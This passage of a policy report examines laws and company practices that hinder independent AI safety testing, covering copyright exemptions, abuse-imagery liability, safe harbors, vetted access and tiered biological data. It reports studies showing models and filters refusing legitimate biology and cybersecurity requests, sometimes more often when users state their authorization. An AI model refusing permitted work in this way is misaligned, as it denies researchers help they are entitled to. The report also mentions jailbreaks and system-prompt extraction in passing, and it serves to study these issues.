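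Perlmutter found little evidence that section 1201 had deterred anyone. The supporters cited a study in which researchers had cut back their tests of Ernie, a chatbot made by the Chinese company Baidu, because it suspended accounts after repeated attempts. Baidu's enforcement caused that loss, not American copyright law. The same researchers had tested chatbots from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google without reporting any trouble, and other studies in the record had tested commercial models with no apparent difficulty. The supporters gave no specific example of a project dropped because of the law, though they said it had a chilling effect.

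The supporters had a strong reason to look for an example, so their failure to find one is evidence against a chilling effect. It doesn't prove that no chill occurred, because the supporters had the burden of proof and, as Kempner and colleagues found in their pilot interviews, researchers have trouble recalling work they decided against. The NTIA was more willing to believe the academics' general statements. It also thought that testing whether a model can be made to reveal its hidden instructions could violate section 1201.

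The decision may have helped researchers more than its outcome suggests. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, whose staff had worked with the Hacking Policy Council on the case, told AI testers that they had "cause to celebrate", because they could now cite the office's view if a company threatened to sue over common methods. But a court could disagree, and researchers could still face claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act or for breaking encryption.

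Perlmutter also cautioned that granting an exemption for research that was probably already legal could imply that similar research without an exemption was illegal. An unnecessary exemption could therefore deter some researchers it did not cover.

### Images that are illegal to create

Criminal law is a serious obstacle to testing whether an AI model can produce child sexual abuse imagery. The most direct test is to ask the model for such an image, but if its safeguards fail and it produces one, the tester may have committed a crime by creating and possessing it.

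Testers cannot assume that AI-generated child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is legal just because no real child appears in it. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a ban on virtual child pornography. Traverse Legal's *Is AI-Generated CSAM Illegal?* explains that Congress then wrote a narrower law, which expressly covers computer-generated images if they are legally obscene. Longpre and colleagues note that a company's promise not to sue its testers would not protect them from criminal prosecution.

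This problem affects the companies' own employees as well as outsiders. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, wrote about it in the *New York Times* after a scandal over sexual imagery produced by xAI's chatbot Grok. In the passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, she argues that the law does not properly distinguish well-meaning testers from malicious users, which "frightens companies" away from rigorous testing. According to Newser's summary, she compares their position with that of security researchers before the Justice Department's 2022 policy.

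In its *Child Protection Blueprint*, OpenAI asks US states to protect good-faith work to prevent child sexual abuse imagery and to clarify when an attempt to create it is a crime. The clarification matters to testers because a prompt might count as an attempt even if the model refuses it. OpenAI has an interest in the answer because its own staff could face the same risk.

People who share a model for others to study could also be at legal risk in some countries. Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues (2026) warn in *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* that developers and researchers who provide a generative model may be criminally liable for abuse imagery that users make with it. Goger works for Bavaria's cybercrime prosecution office, so the warning reflects some knowledge of how prosecutors think.

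All this is legal analysis and argument, so it does not show how many tests people have abandoned, and there seems to be no known case of a good-faith tester facing charges. If the law does forbid a test, losing that test is not a chilling effect as defined here, although Congress probably did not have AI testers in mind. The law's strictness also has a purpose, because offenders could exploit a broad exemption by claiming to be researchers, and some image models were trained on photographs of real abuse, as Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* points out.

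### Safeguards that block ordinary science

Researchers who have permission to use a model may also find that it won't answer their questions. Companies train models to refuse dangerous requests, and many add a separate filter that can block a request before the model responds. In 2026 several groups measured how often these safeguards stopped legitimate work in biology and computer security. They mostly tested scientific tasks rather than AI safety research, but safety researchers often need to ask about the same things.

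Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, gave 19 models the same protein design tasks with different targets. One task, for example, was to design a protein that binds tightly to a human protein, to a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, or to a bacterial toxin. They also wrote 15 plainly harmful requests that any well-designed model should refuse. These are the refusal rates for six of the models:

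| Model | Human proteins | Proteins from dangerous pathogens | Select agents, toxins and the most dangerous pathogens | Plainly harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot AI) | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 32.9% | 91.9% | 100% | 100% |
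| Grok 4.20 (xAI) | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 (Mistral) | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 1.3% |

Thirteen of the 19 models refused 6 percent or less of the requests about human proteins. A biologist could therefore avoid most refusals by choosing another model, though some of the most permissive ones also answered nearly all the plainly harmful requests. Grok 4.20 refused the harmful requests while still helping with almost all the harmless ones.

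Stricter safeguards did not always make Anthropic's models better at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones. Claude Opus 4.5 already refused every request in the most dangerous group, so Opus 4.7 could not improve on that, but it refused more than twice as many requests about human proteins.

Weidener and colleagues measure a model's judgment by subtracting its refusal rate for human proteins from its refusal rate for the most dangerous group. Grok 4.20 scores 79 percentage points, Opus 4.5 scores 67 and Opus 4.7 scores 23. This measure counts every refusal in the most dangerous group as correct, although those requests also described legitimate research. A protein that binds to a toxin could be developed into an antidote, so a model that always refuses such requests could obstruct the development of useful medicine and still get a high score.

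*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) used tasks closer to a scientist's daily work. Experts adapted 61 routine tasks from published research, such as designing proteins that could help develop a treatment for cobra venom, and invented 46 tasks with a hidden hazard, such as a request to produce a protein that turns out to be a toxin. Across 16 combinations of models and the software used to run them, refusal rates ranged from 7 to 74 percent for the routine tasks and from 1 to 62 percent for the hazardous ones. Most combinations refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones.

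That comparison sounds worse than it is, because the routine tasks often contained alarming words such as "pathogen", while the experts had deliberately kept such words out of the hazardous ones. The comparison does show that the safeguards react strongly to wording. But the tasks were not a random sample of biology, so a typical biologist would probably see fewer refusals. Wintermute and colleagues also say that some companies might reasonably refuse some of the routine tasks.

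Most of the refusals came from the companies' filters. With GPT-5.5, for example, the filter blocked 40 percent of routine tasks and the model itself refused only 4 percent. The filters also hindered the safety research. Wintermute and colleagues wanted to know whether models could recognize a hidden danger when they could examine the data, but the filters stopped so many requests that few such decisions were left to study. Some models seemed to catch more hazards when asked to judge a request instead of carrying it out, but the sample was too small to be sure.

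*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,390 requests made to AI models during a competition in which American students defend computer networks against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but the models refused or gave evasive or watered-down help in 12.2 percent of cases. This rate was 43.8 percent for requests about making a system more secure and 34.3 percent for requests about analyzing malicious software. It was 30.5 percent for requests that contained terms associated with attacks and 11.2 percent for the others.

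The models were more likely to refuse students who said they had permission. They refused 21.8 percent of requests that mentioned the competition or the user's defensive role, compared with 11.6 percent of the rest. Students may have explained themselves more often when a request sounded suspicious, which could explain part of the gap, but a further test on the same tasks suggested that the explanations also caused some of the refusals. Campbell and colleagues suspect that the models had learned to associate such claims with attackers who lie about their purpose.

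These results are already out of date, because the three models in the study came out in 2024. Biology safeguards have also changed quickly. In August 2026, Anthropic cut the number of biology blocks on its Claude Fable 5 model by about 85 percent to reduce false alarms, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. This suggests that Anthropic thought many of the earlier blocks were mistakes. It still blocked dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology.

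The next month, bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) reported that Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5.5 refused to research how a laboratory method removes human cells from patient samples so that scientists can identify the microbes in them. The older Opus 5 and all four leading open-weight models answered. A molecular biologist scored the best open-weight answers at 85 percent and the Opus 5 answer at 75 percent. This was only one question, but the refusal did not prevent the research and gave the scientist a reason to switch to another company's model.

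A refusal like this is not exactly a chilling effect, because software blocks the request whether or not the researcher is afraid. There would be a chilling effect if researchers stopped asking such questions or dropped projects that depended on the answers. The 2026 studies measured refusals by models and did not track what scientists did next. They also show that independent testing continues, since outsiders sent thousands of provocative requests to commercial models and published the results.

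### Why companies restrict access

The companies have trouble blocking only dangerous users, who are rare and can look like everyone else. Suppose a million people ask a model about biology, and 100 of them want to make a weapon. A very good filter catches 95 of the 100 and wrongly blocks only 1 percent of the rest. It still blocks 9,999 innocent people, about 99 percent of everyone it blocks. A company may reasonably decide that stopping the 95 is worth it, especially if one of them could start an epidemic.

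The danger has become more credible as the models have improved. Weidener and colleagues cite a test on which OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists in their own specialties. In September 2026 Anthropic published cases of people misusing its models. Those people included scientists who had used Claude for research relevant to biological weapons, as Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*.

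Anthropic blocked several of these scientists' accounts but could not establish whether they had criminal aims, according to a *New York Times* report summarized by the Russian news site Life.ru in *Anthropic закрыла учёным доступ к Claude из-за риска создания биооружия* (2026). The company may have interrupted a weapons project or cut off legitimate research. If it could not determine which after investigating, an automatic filter has little chance of distinguishing the two from a single request.

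Companies also have commercial reasons for restricting access. They want to protect trade secrets and users' data, and each request uses computing power. Perlmutter noted that heavy use by outside researchers might make it harder to offer free or cheap services. A company can also use its safety rules to avoid bad publicity. Outsiders often cannot tell why a company banned someone, because it can cite the same clause whether the person embarrassed it or behaved dangerously.

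A company could reduce these conflicts by checking who its users are and giving trusted researchers more freedom. Some companies already have access programs for researchers, but in 2024 Longpre and colleagues found that applicants with contacts at a company seemed to do better and that some applicants never heard back. No company seems to have published how many researchers apply to its program or how many it rejects, so it is hard to know whether these programs have improved. Wintermute and colleagues argue that a service for verified scientists should not have the same limits as one open to the public. The students' experience suggests that a company would have to verify scientists outside the chat, since anyone can claim to be a researcher in a chat.

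## Ways to protect AI safety research while restricting misuse

Verifying scientists is one way to let them test AI models without giving the same freedom to people who want to do harm. Lawmakers have also exempted some research from AI laws, and researchers have asked companies to promise not to punish good-faith testers. Some proposals would authorize named organizations to test for illegal material, and others would restrict only the most hazardous biological data.

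A virologist who has left her university and works alone might want to test whether a popular chatbot gives dangerous biological advice by asking it several hundred questions, from textbook biology to ways of making a virus spread more easily. The company's terms forbid the riskier questions, and it could close her account or sue her. How much each design helps her depends on whether she qualifies, who decides, how long she must wait, and whether she can tell in advance what is allowed. The risk of each design depends on what an attacker could gain by posing as someone like her.

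### Research exemptions in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which imposes duties on organizations that supply AI systems or use them professionally, exempts research in two clauses. Under Article 2(6), as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, the Act does not apply to AI systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development." Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions. Both clauses have applied since February 2025. According to AI Act Explorer's *Recital 25*, the Act should "respect freedom of science" and not undermine research.

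Developers don't have to apply for these exemptions or wait for approval. They decide for themselves whether they qualify, though a regulator may later disagree. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behavior, considers Article 2(6) narrow and argues that it does not exempt everything a company uses only internally. Using a general-purpose chatbot for scientific research does not make the chatbot exempt.

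The line between laboratory testing and real-world use is also unclear. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* suggests that technical checks with no clinical purpose may still count as developing a medical AI system, while other uses could count as real-world testing. It also describes how a company might exploit this ambiguity, such as by running a system abroad, adding live data to a simulation or splitting a model across several systems.

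These exemptions would do little for the virologist. The Act places few duties on someone who only asks a chatbot questions, and the exemptions do not override the company's terms or reopen a closed account. They would help her if she built her own model purely for research. An attacker would also gain little, because the exemptions do not give anyone access to a model or legalize weapons work. A company could gain more by calling its product research to avoid the Act's duties.

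### California's SB 1047 and SB 53

California's lawmakers tried to spare researchers by regulating only very large models in SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. The final version covered models that used more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations and cost more than $100 million to train, and some expensive modifications of them. The bill would have required developers to hire outside auditors and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes such as mass deaths.

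The bill would have applied directly to few if any universities, but critics expected it to harm them indirectly. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had co-founded an AI company, wrote in *Fortune* in August 2024 that it would cripple academic AI research. Academics often depend on open-weight models, and a company that feared liability for what strangers did with its model might stop releasing new ones. Gun researchers may have lost grants in much the same way, because CDC officials feared Congress.

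Wiener changed the bill in response to criticism. The shutdown requirement would have covered only the copies of a model that its developer controlled, and anyone who spent more than $10 million modifying a model would have become responsible for the new version. He also dropped a proposed new regulator and criminal penalties for false statements. These changes weakened the critics' case, though a cautious company could still have worried about what "reasonable care" meant for an open release.

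Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it focused on the size and cost of models and not on how people used them. A year later he signed Wiener's narrower SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026:

| | SB 1047, final version | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models above 10<sup>26</sup> calculations and $100 million | Developers of models above 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, with annual revenue above $500 million |
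| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm | Publish a safety plan and follow it |
| Ability to shut models down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Required every year | Not required |

Nobody can check the predictions about SB 1047, including Li's, because the bill never took effect. Seeing no chilling effect in SB 53's first year would not disprove them, because SB 53 leaves out the shutdown requirement and the duty of care that critics had blamed for the expected chill. No study seems to have found that SB 53 reduced academic research or open releases. Such a study would be hard to do, because universities in California and elsewhere depend on models from the same few companies, so comparing them would not work. Those companies also have commercial reasons to keep their best models private.

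SB 53 does not forbid the virologist's test, but it does not protect her from the company, because its whistleblower protections cover certain employees and not outside testers. She may benefit from its transparency rules, which require large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. She could compare these with her own results.

### A promise not to sue or suspend

The 2024 safe harbor proposal by Longpre and colleagues addresses the virologist's problem more directly. They want AI companies to make two promises to good-faith researchers. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would agree not to sue them under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act or section 1201. It would also waive any terms of service that forbid the research, and if someone else sued them, it would make it known that the research was done in good faith. Under a technical safe harbor, the company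 would make all reasonable efforts not to penalize researchers' accounts and would restore any it had wrongly suspended.

In return, researchers would test only systems the company had opened to testing and would avoid harming users. They would report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If they came across other people's private data, they would have to stop, report it and delete their copies.

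The legal promise depends on researchers' conduct rather than their employer, so the virologist would qualify and could start at once. If the company later accused her of bad faith, a court could decide, whereas in 2024 Meta and Anthropic had reserved that decision for themselves. Someone posing as a researcher would gain little, because the promise would not cover misuse and a person planning a biological attack is unlikely to worry about a lawsuit over terms of service. In a post for the Knight First Amendment Institute, some of the people who proposed the promise argue that the existing rules discourage honest researchers from looking for the flaws that malicious users exploit.

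The technical safe harbor is harder to run, because the company's software might close the virologist's account before anyone knew what she was doing. Longpre and colleagues suggest two solutions. Universities or nonprofits could approve researchers in advance, give them access through the organization's account, and take responsibility for any misuse. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for researchers who study Meta's social media data. Alternatively, the company could suspend accounts as usual but offer a transparent appeal, ideally with independent reviewers.

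An impostor could gain more from this promise than from the legal one, because they could ask dangerous questions for longer before losing the account. But the company could keep its filters on under either promise. The virologist would be testing the same chatbot that the public uses, so an impostor would get only the answers that the safeguards failed to stop.

These safe harbors remain largely voluntary and incomplete. According to Stanford HAI, after the proposal appeared, Anthropic started paying for reports of "universal jailbreaks" (general methods of getting past a model's safeguards) in areas such as biological weapons. Anthropic would then pay the virologist for finding a general method, but perhaps not for showing that the chatbot answers a few plainly worded questions it should refuse.

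In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) asked Congress to extend a Pentagon bug bounty from security flaws to unsafe behavior by AI models. They also wanted a pending bill on social media research to protect people who test AI. Several companies had told them they would not change their policies until the government required it. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* still described a legal safe harbor as a matter for future legislation. It urged companies in the meantime to publish testing permissions and promise not to retaliate against researchers who find flaws.

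### Reporting a flaw to every company it affects

In 2025 Longpre and a larger group followed up with *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a proposal for handling the flaws researchers find. They called for standard reports, disclosure programs that protect people who report any kind of flaw, and a shared system for notifying every affected company.

If the virologist finds a wording that gets dangerous advice from four companies' chatbots, she might have to find and complete four different forms. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems in *FLARE-AI* (2026) and found that their forms had between seven and 53 fields. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports, which matters to someone who fears losing her account. Many AI researchers did not know which systems existed, and the group found little evidence that AI companies shared reports with competitors whose models might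 have the same flaw.

Their answer is FLARE-AI, a free reporting tool with six required fields. The virologist could download her report and send it herself, or have the tool send it to the companies, government agencies and databases she chose. It does not store reports centrally. If a flaw involves child sexual abuse material, the tool directs the user to the proper authorities instead of accepting the report.

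By June 2026 a demonstration version of the tool was online and several organizations had agreed to connect to it, but Longpre and colleagues had not yet measured whether it led to more reports. They still consider safe harbors essential because the tool makes reporting easier but doesn't protect the person who reports.

### Authorized testing for abuse imagery

Testing whether an AI model can produce child sexual abuse imagery carries a risk of prosecution. In November 2025 the British government proposed to address this risk with an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill. The amendment would let ministers authorize AI developers and child protection organizations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to run these tests. The bill was still before Parliament at the end of 2025.

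Under this design, a tester has to wait for the government's approval. Once approved, the tester should know fairly clearly what is allowed. An impostor who won approval would gain legal cover for making abuse images, which is a strong reason to keep the list of approved testers short and to control how they store what they produce.

The proposal would not help the virologist, because it does not cover biology and an individual would be unlikely to get on the list. A version that covered biology might not help her much either. Asking a chatbot about viruses is not generally a crime, so her main obstacle is the company that runs the chatbot, which could still close her account even if the government gave her permission to test.

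### Vetted access to models with fewer restrictions

The companies have moved fastest on programs that relax a model's safeguards for users they have vetted. They argue that defenders need tools as powerful as the attackers'. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three levels of access for security professionals in October. The company acknowledged that the safeguards on its generally available models blocked most cybersecurity work.

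In biology, Anthropic offers the same model with two levels of safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the public can use Claude Fable 5.1, while vetted users can use Claude Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards. Anthropic developed its access program for life scientists with the US government. At release, only a set of US organizations could use Mythos 5.1, but Anthropic planned to admit others in the US and abroad.

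Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reports that OpenAI offered a specialized biology model to selected business customers with strong security controls. For its mainstream models, OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* lists biosafety and biosecurity among the approved uses, so the virologist's topic might qualify. But applicants must show that they belong to an organization and that the research fits its mission, so the virologist, who works alone, would not qualify. The organization must also have someone responsible for insider threats and report any suspected misuse within 24 hours. The terms set no deadline for a decision, and OpenAI can end access "in its sole discretion."

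OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes another program, still under construction at the time, for institutions that already have contracts with the company. In it, OpenAI concedes that the standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers."

Even if the virologist were given vetted access, it might not answer her question. She wants to know how the public chatbot will respond, and she can't learn that from a version with looser safeguards. A full test also needs the looser version, because it can show what information the model can provide and therefore how much harm could follow if the public safeguards failed.

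Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, propose a way to decide who gets which answers. Fifteen experts wrote 542 questions and sorted them into three groups:

| Questions | Example | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 144 on ordinary biology and safe questions about risky topics | Common laboratory techniques | Everyone |
| 149 on dual-use research | General methods of engineering viruses | Verified scientists |
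| 249 on the most dangerous topics | Ways to get hold of a live, high-risk pathogen | Nobody, except specially vetted biosecurity experts who test models |

They put these questions to 52 models, much as the virologist plans to do. The models refused between 5.6 and 96.4 percent of the questions in the two restricted groups. Most answered over 98 percent of the safe questions, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, which refused the largest share of restricted questions, answered only 76.3 percent of the safe ones. Most of its mistakes concerned topics near the boundary, such as virology and biosafety.

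The results were soon out of date. When Marshall and colleagues repeated the test on four leading models in July 2026, weeks after the first run, three had changed substantially. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on restricted questions had risen from 45.5 to 73.5 percent, while GPT-5.5's had fallen from 67.2 to 52.3 percent. One-time permission to test would therefore be of limited use, since researchers need to repeat their tests as companies change their models.

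An impostor gains more from vetted access than from a safe harbor, because the company removes some of its safeguards for vetted users. Suppose 2,000 researchers and 20 would-be attackers apply. If the company accepts 90 percent of the researchers and 5 percent of the attackers, it gives 1,800 researchers the access they need and lets in one attacker. That tradeoff could be good for routine laboratory methods but terrible for instructions that could start a pandemic, which supports having more than one level of access.

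An attacker may not need to pose as anyone to get help, because DeepSeek-V3.1, the most permissive model tested, answered 379 of the 398 restricted questions. But Marshall and colleagues recorded only whether a model gave a substantive answer, not whether the answer was correct. Vetting at the leading companies is still useful if their models give better help than the permissive ones.

### Restricting a small part of biological data

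Some biological AI models predict proteins or genomes and do not converse with users. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that these models cannot refuse a harmful request because they cannot detect the user's intent. One alternative to relying on refusals is to control the data that people would need to train a dangerous model.

There is some evidence that leaving certain viral data out of the training of biological AI models could limit misuse. The developers of ESM3 and Evo 2 did this, and the models performed worse on tasks involving the excluded viruses. When researchers later gave Evo 2 data on viruses that infect humans, it got better at predicting the genetic sequences of such viruses. But leaving out data is not a complete safeguard. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that ESM3 could still reconstruct known hazardous proteins in a large share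 of attempts when testers supplied parts of them.

Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose five levels of control for newly created data:

| Level | Type of data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | Open |
| 1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants or fungi | Managed, with records of use |
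| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics move between species or escape detection | Only for people with a verified identity |
| 3 | How viruses that infect humans spread, cause disease or resist treatment | Only for approved uses |
| 4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous | Only after advance screening |

For the top two levels, scientists would usually run their programs on a secure computer system instead of downloading the data. Reviewers would check the results before release. An impostor who got in might still learn something dangerous, but would find it hard to copy the data or avoid leaving a trail.

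The controls would not affect the virologist's test of an existing chatbot, but they would matter if she wanted to train a model herself to see how much dangerous data improved it. Researchers would classify their own data before collecting it, and trained committees would check the classification by a guaranteed deadline. An independent body would hear appeals. Bloomfield and colleagues included these protections because NIH committees have sometimes taken months to decide who may use human genetic data, and scientists have complained that some decisions seemed arbitrary. The rules would apply to private laboratories as well as those with federal grants, which would make them harder to avoid but would also extend any chilling effect to more people.

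Bloomfield and colleagues have not yet defined precisely which data to restrict. They criticize earlier policies for asking scientists what is "reasonably anticipated" to make a pathogen more infectious, but their own draft levels use the same phrase to classify data by what it would teach an AI system. They want an expert board to replace such wording with specific lists of viruses, types of data and quantities.

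Another objection is that controls could delay the response to an outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises this question about the early days of the pandemic. Scientists began designing vaccines within days of receiving the virus's genome in January 2020, and under the draft levels even a new viral genome could fall into level 1. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for pathogens causing a significant outbreak, but this would answer the objection only if someone could declare the exception almost immediately, before anyone knew how serious the outbreak was.

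More than 100 researchers have endorsed the general approach, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026). *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), a related article in *Science*, calls for regular reviews so that governments can refine the restrictions. The controls remain a proposal, and the US funding policy of July 2026 does not restrict most purely computational biology.

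### Comparing the designs

| Design | Who qualifies | Who decides | Speed | Clarity of the boundary | What an impostor could gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU research exemptions | Developers of unreleased or research-only AI | The developer, then regulators | Immediate | Unclear near real-world use | Freedom from the Act's duties |
| Legal safe harbor | Anyone who follows the testing rules | The company, then a court | Immediate | As clear as the company's rules | Little |
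| Technical safe harbor | Anyone who follows the testing rules | Ideally, independent reviewers | Depends on the review | As clear as the company's rules | More time before losing an account |
| UK authorized testing | Approved developers and child protection groups | Ministers | Slow | Fairly clear once approved | Legal cover for making abuse images |
| Vetted access | Mostly organizations | The company, sometimes with the government | No deadline in OpenAI's biology terms | Listed uses, but the company can withdraw access | Answers that the public version blocks |
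| Tiered data | Scientists approved for each level | Committees, with independent appeals | Guaranteed deadline | Still to be worked out | Hazardous data, under supervision |

The virologist would benefit most from both safe harbors, because she needs to keep her account and doesn't need weaker safeguards. The company is unlikely to sue a scientist developing a vaccine, but its filters may block the work, so vetted access is more useful to that scientist. A company that offers only vetted access may help many biologists without making it any less risky for outsiders to criticize its public products.

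### Can safety findings help attackers?

Publishing the results of safety testing may add some risk, because a less skilled attacker may learn about a flaw only from a published paper, even if a government's hackers could discover it themselves. Klyman and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that safety testing adds no risk, since, in their view, foreign adversaries will find the flaws anyway and secrecy is a poor defense.

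Researchers can reduce this risk by choosing what to publish. Marshall and colleagues found that most of the 52 models answered every question on one dangerous topic. They reported the problem but gave the topic a code name. The virologist could likewise publish how often the chatbot gave dangerous advice and send the questions only to the company, but other researchers could not easily check her work.

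The usual 90-day delay before publishing a security flaw may not be enough for AI. A software company can often fix a flaw in that time, but an AI developer may not know how to fix one in its model, and it can't repair copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. For the most dangerous findings, the rules may have to allow a longer delay, with an independent reviewer to stop companies from using the delay to hide embarrassing results.

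### Can researchers prove good faith?

Harmful and beneficial biology can look the same. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists make by growing the pathogen they want to protect against. Even suspicious behavior may not reveal a user's aims. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports that the scientists whose accounts Anthropic blocked over possible weapons research had evaded geographic restrictions and obscured the purpose of their work.

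Supporters of safe harbors want to judge researchers by their conduct, which is easier to check than their motives. A virologist, for example, could register her plan in advance, use her own name, keep a record of every question she asked and report what she found. Someone who hid their identity and reported nothing would have trouble claiming protection.

An attacker could follow all these rules and still keep the answers. This matters less for a legal safe harbor, since a company or prosecutor can act once the misuse comes to light. But judging conduct afterwards is a poor way to control access to instructions for a biological weapon, because nobody can take the knowledge back. So it makes sense to check people in advance only if they want the safeguards loosened, and to let others test the public version without permission.

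### Vetting and insiders

Klyman and colleagues say that much existing safety research comes from laboratories with direct connections to the companies they assess. Requirements such as OpenAI's could reinforce this pattern, because large universities already have security staff and lawyers, which independent researchers lack. The companies' motive is reasonable, since an organization can supervise its members and has a reputation to lose.

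Universities and nonprofits could sponsor outside researchers, as Longpre and colleagues propose. But a sponsor responsible for all misuse may be as cautious as the universities that block lawful experiments, and may turn away a virologist. Sponsors might accept more researchers if they were responsible only for failing to carry out agreed checks.

### Companies that choose their examiners

A company that controls access to its models can favor friendly researchers or cut off critics. The 2024 safe harbor proposal would have companies promise not to limit research on the grounds that it may be against their interests. That promise is hard to enforce if each company judges its own compliance.

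Companies need to act quickly when an account looks dangerous, and waiting for an outside committee could be reckless, but they don't need the final say. A company could suspend the virologist's account at once and have an independent reviewer decide within, say, two weeks whether to restore it. The reviewer would need to see the company's evidence, some of which the company might want to keep secret so that attackers don't learn how it detects them. Bloomfield and colleagues want a similar separation for biological data, with decisions made by people who neither fund the scientists nor are hostile to them.
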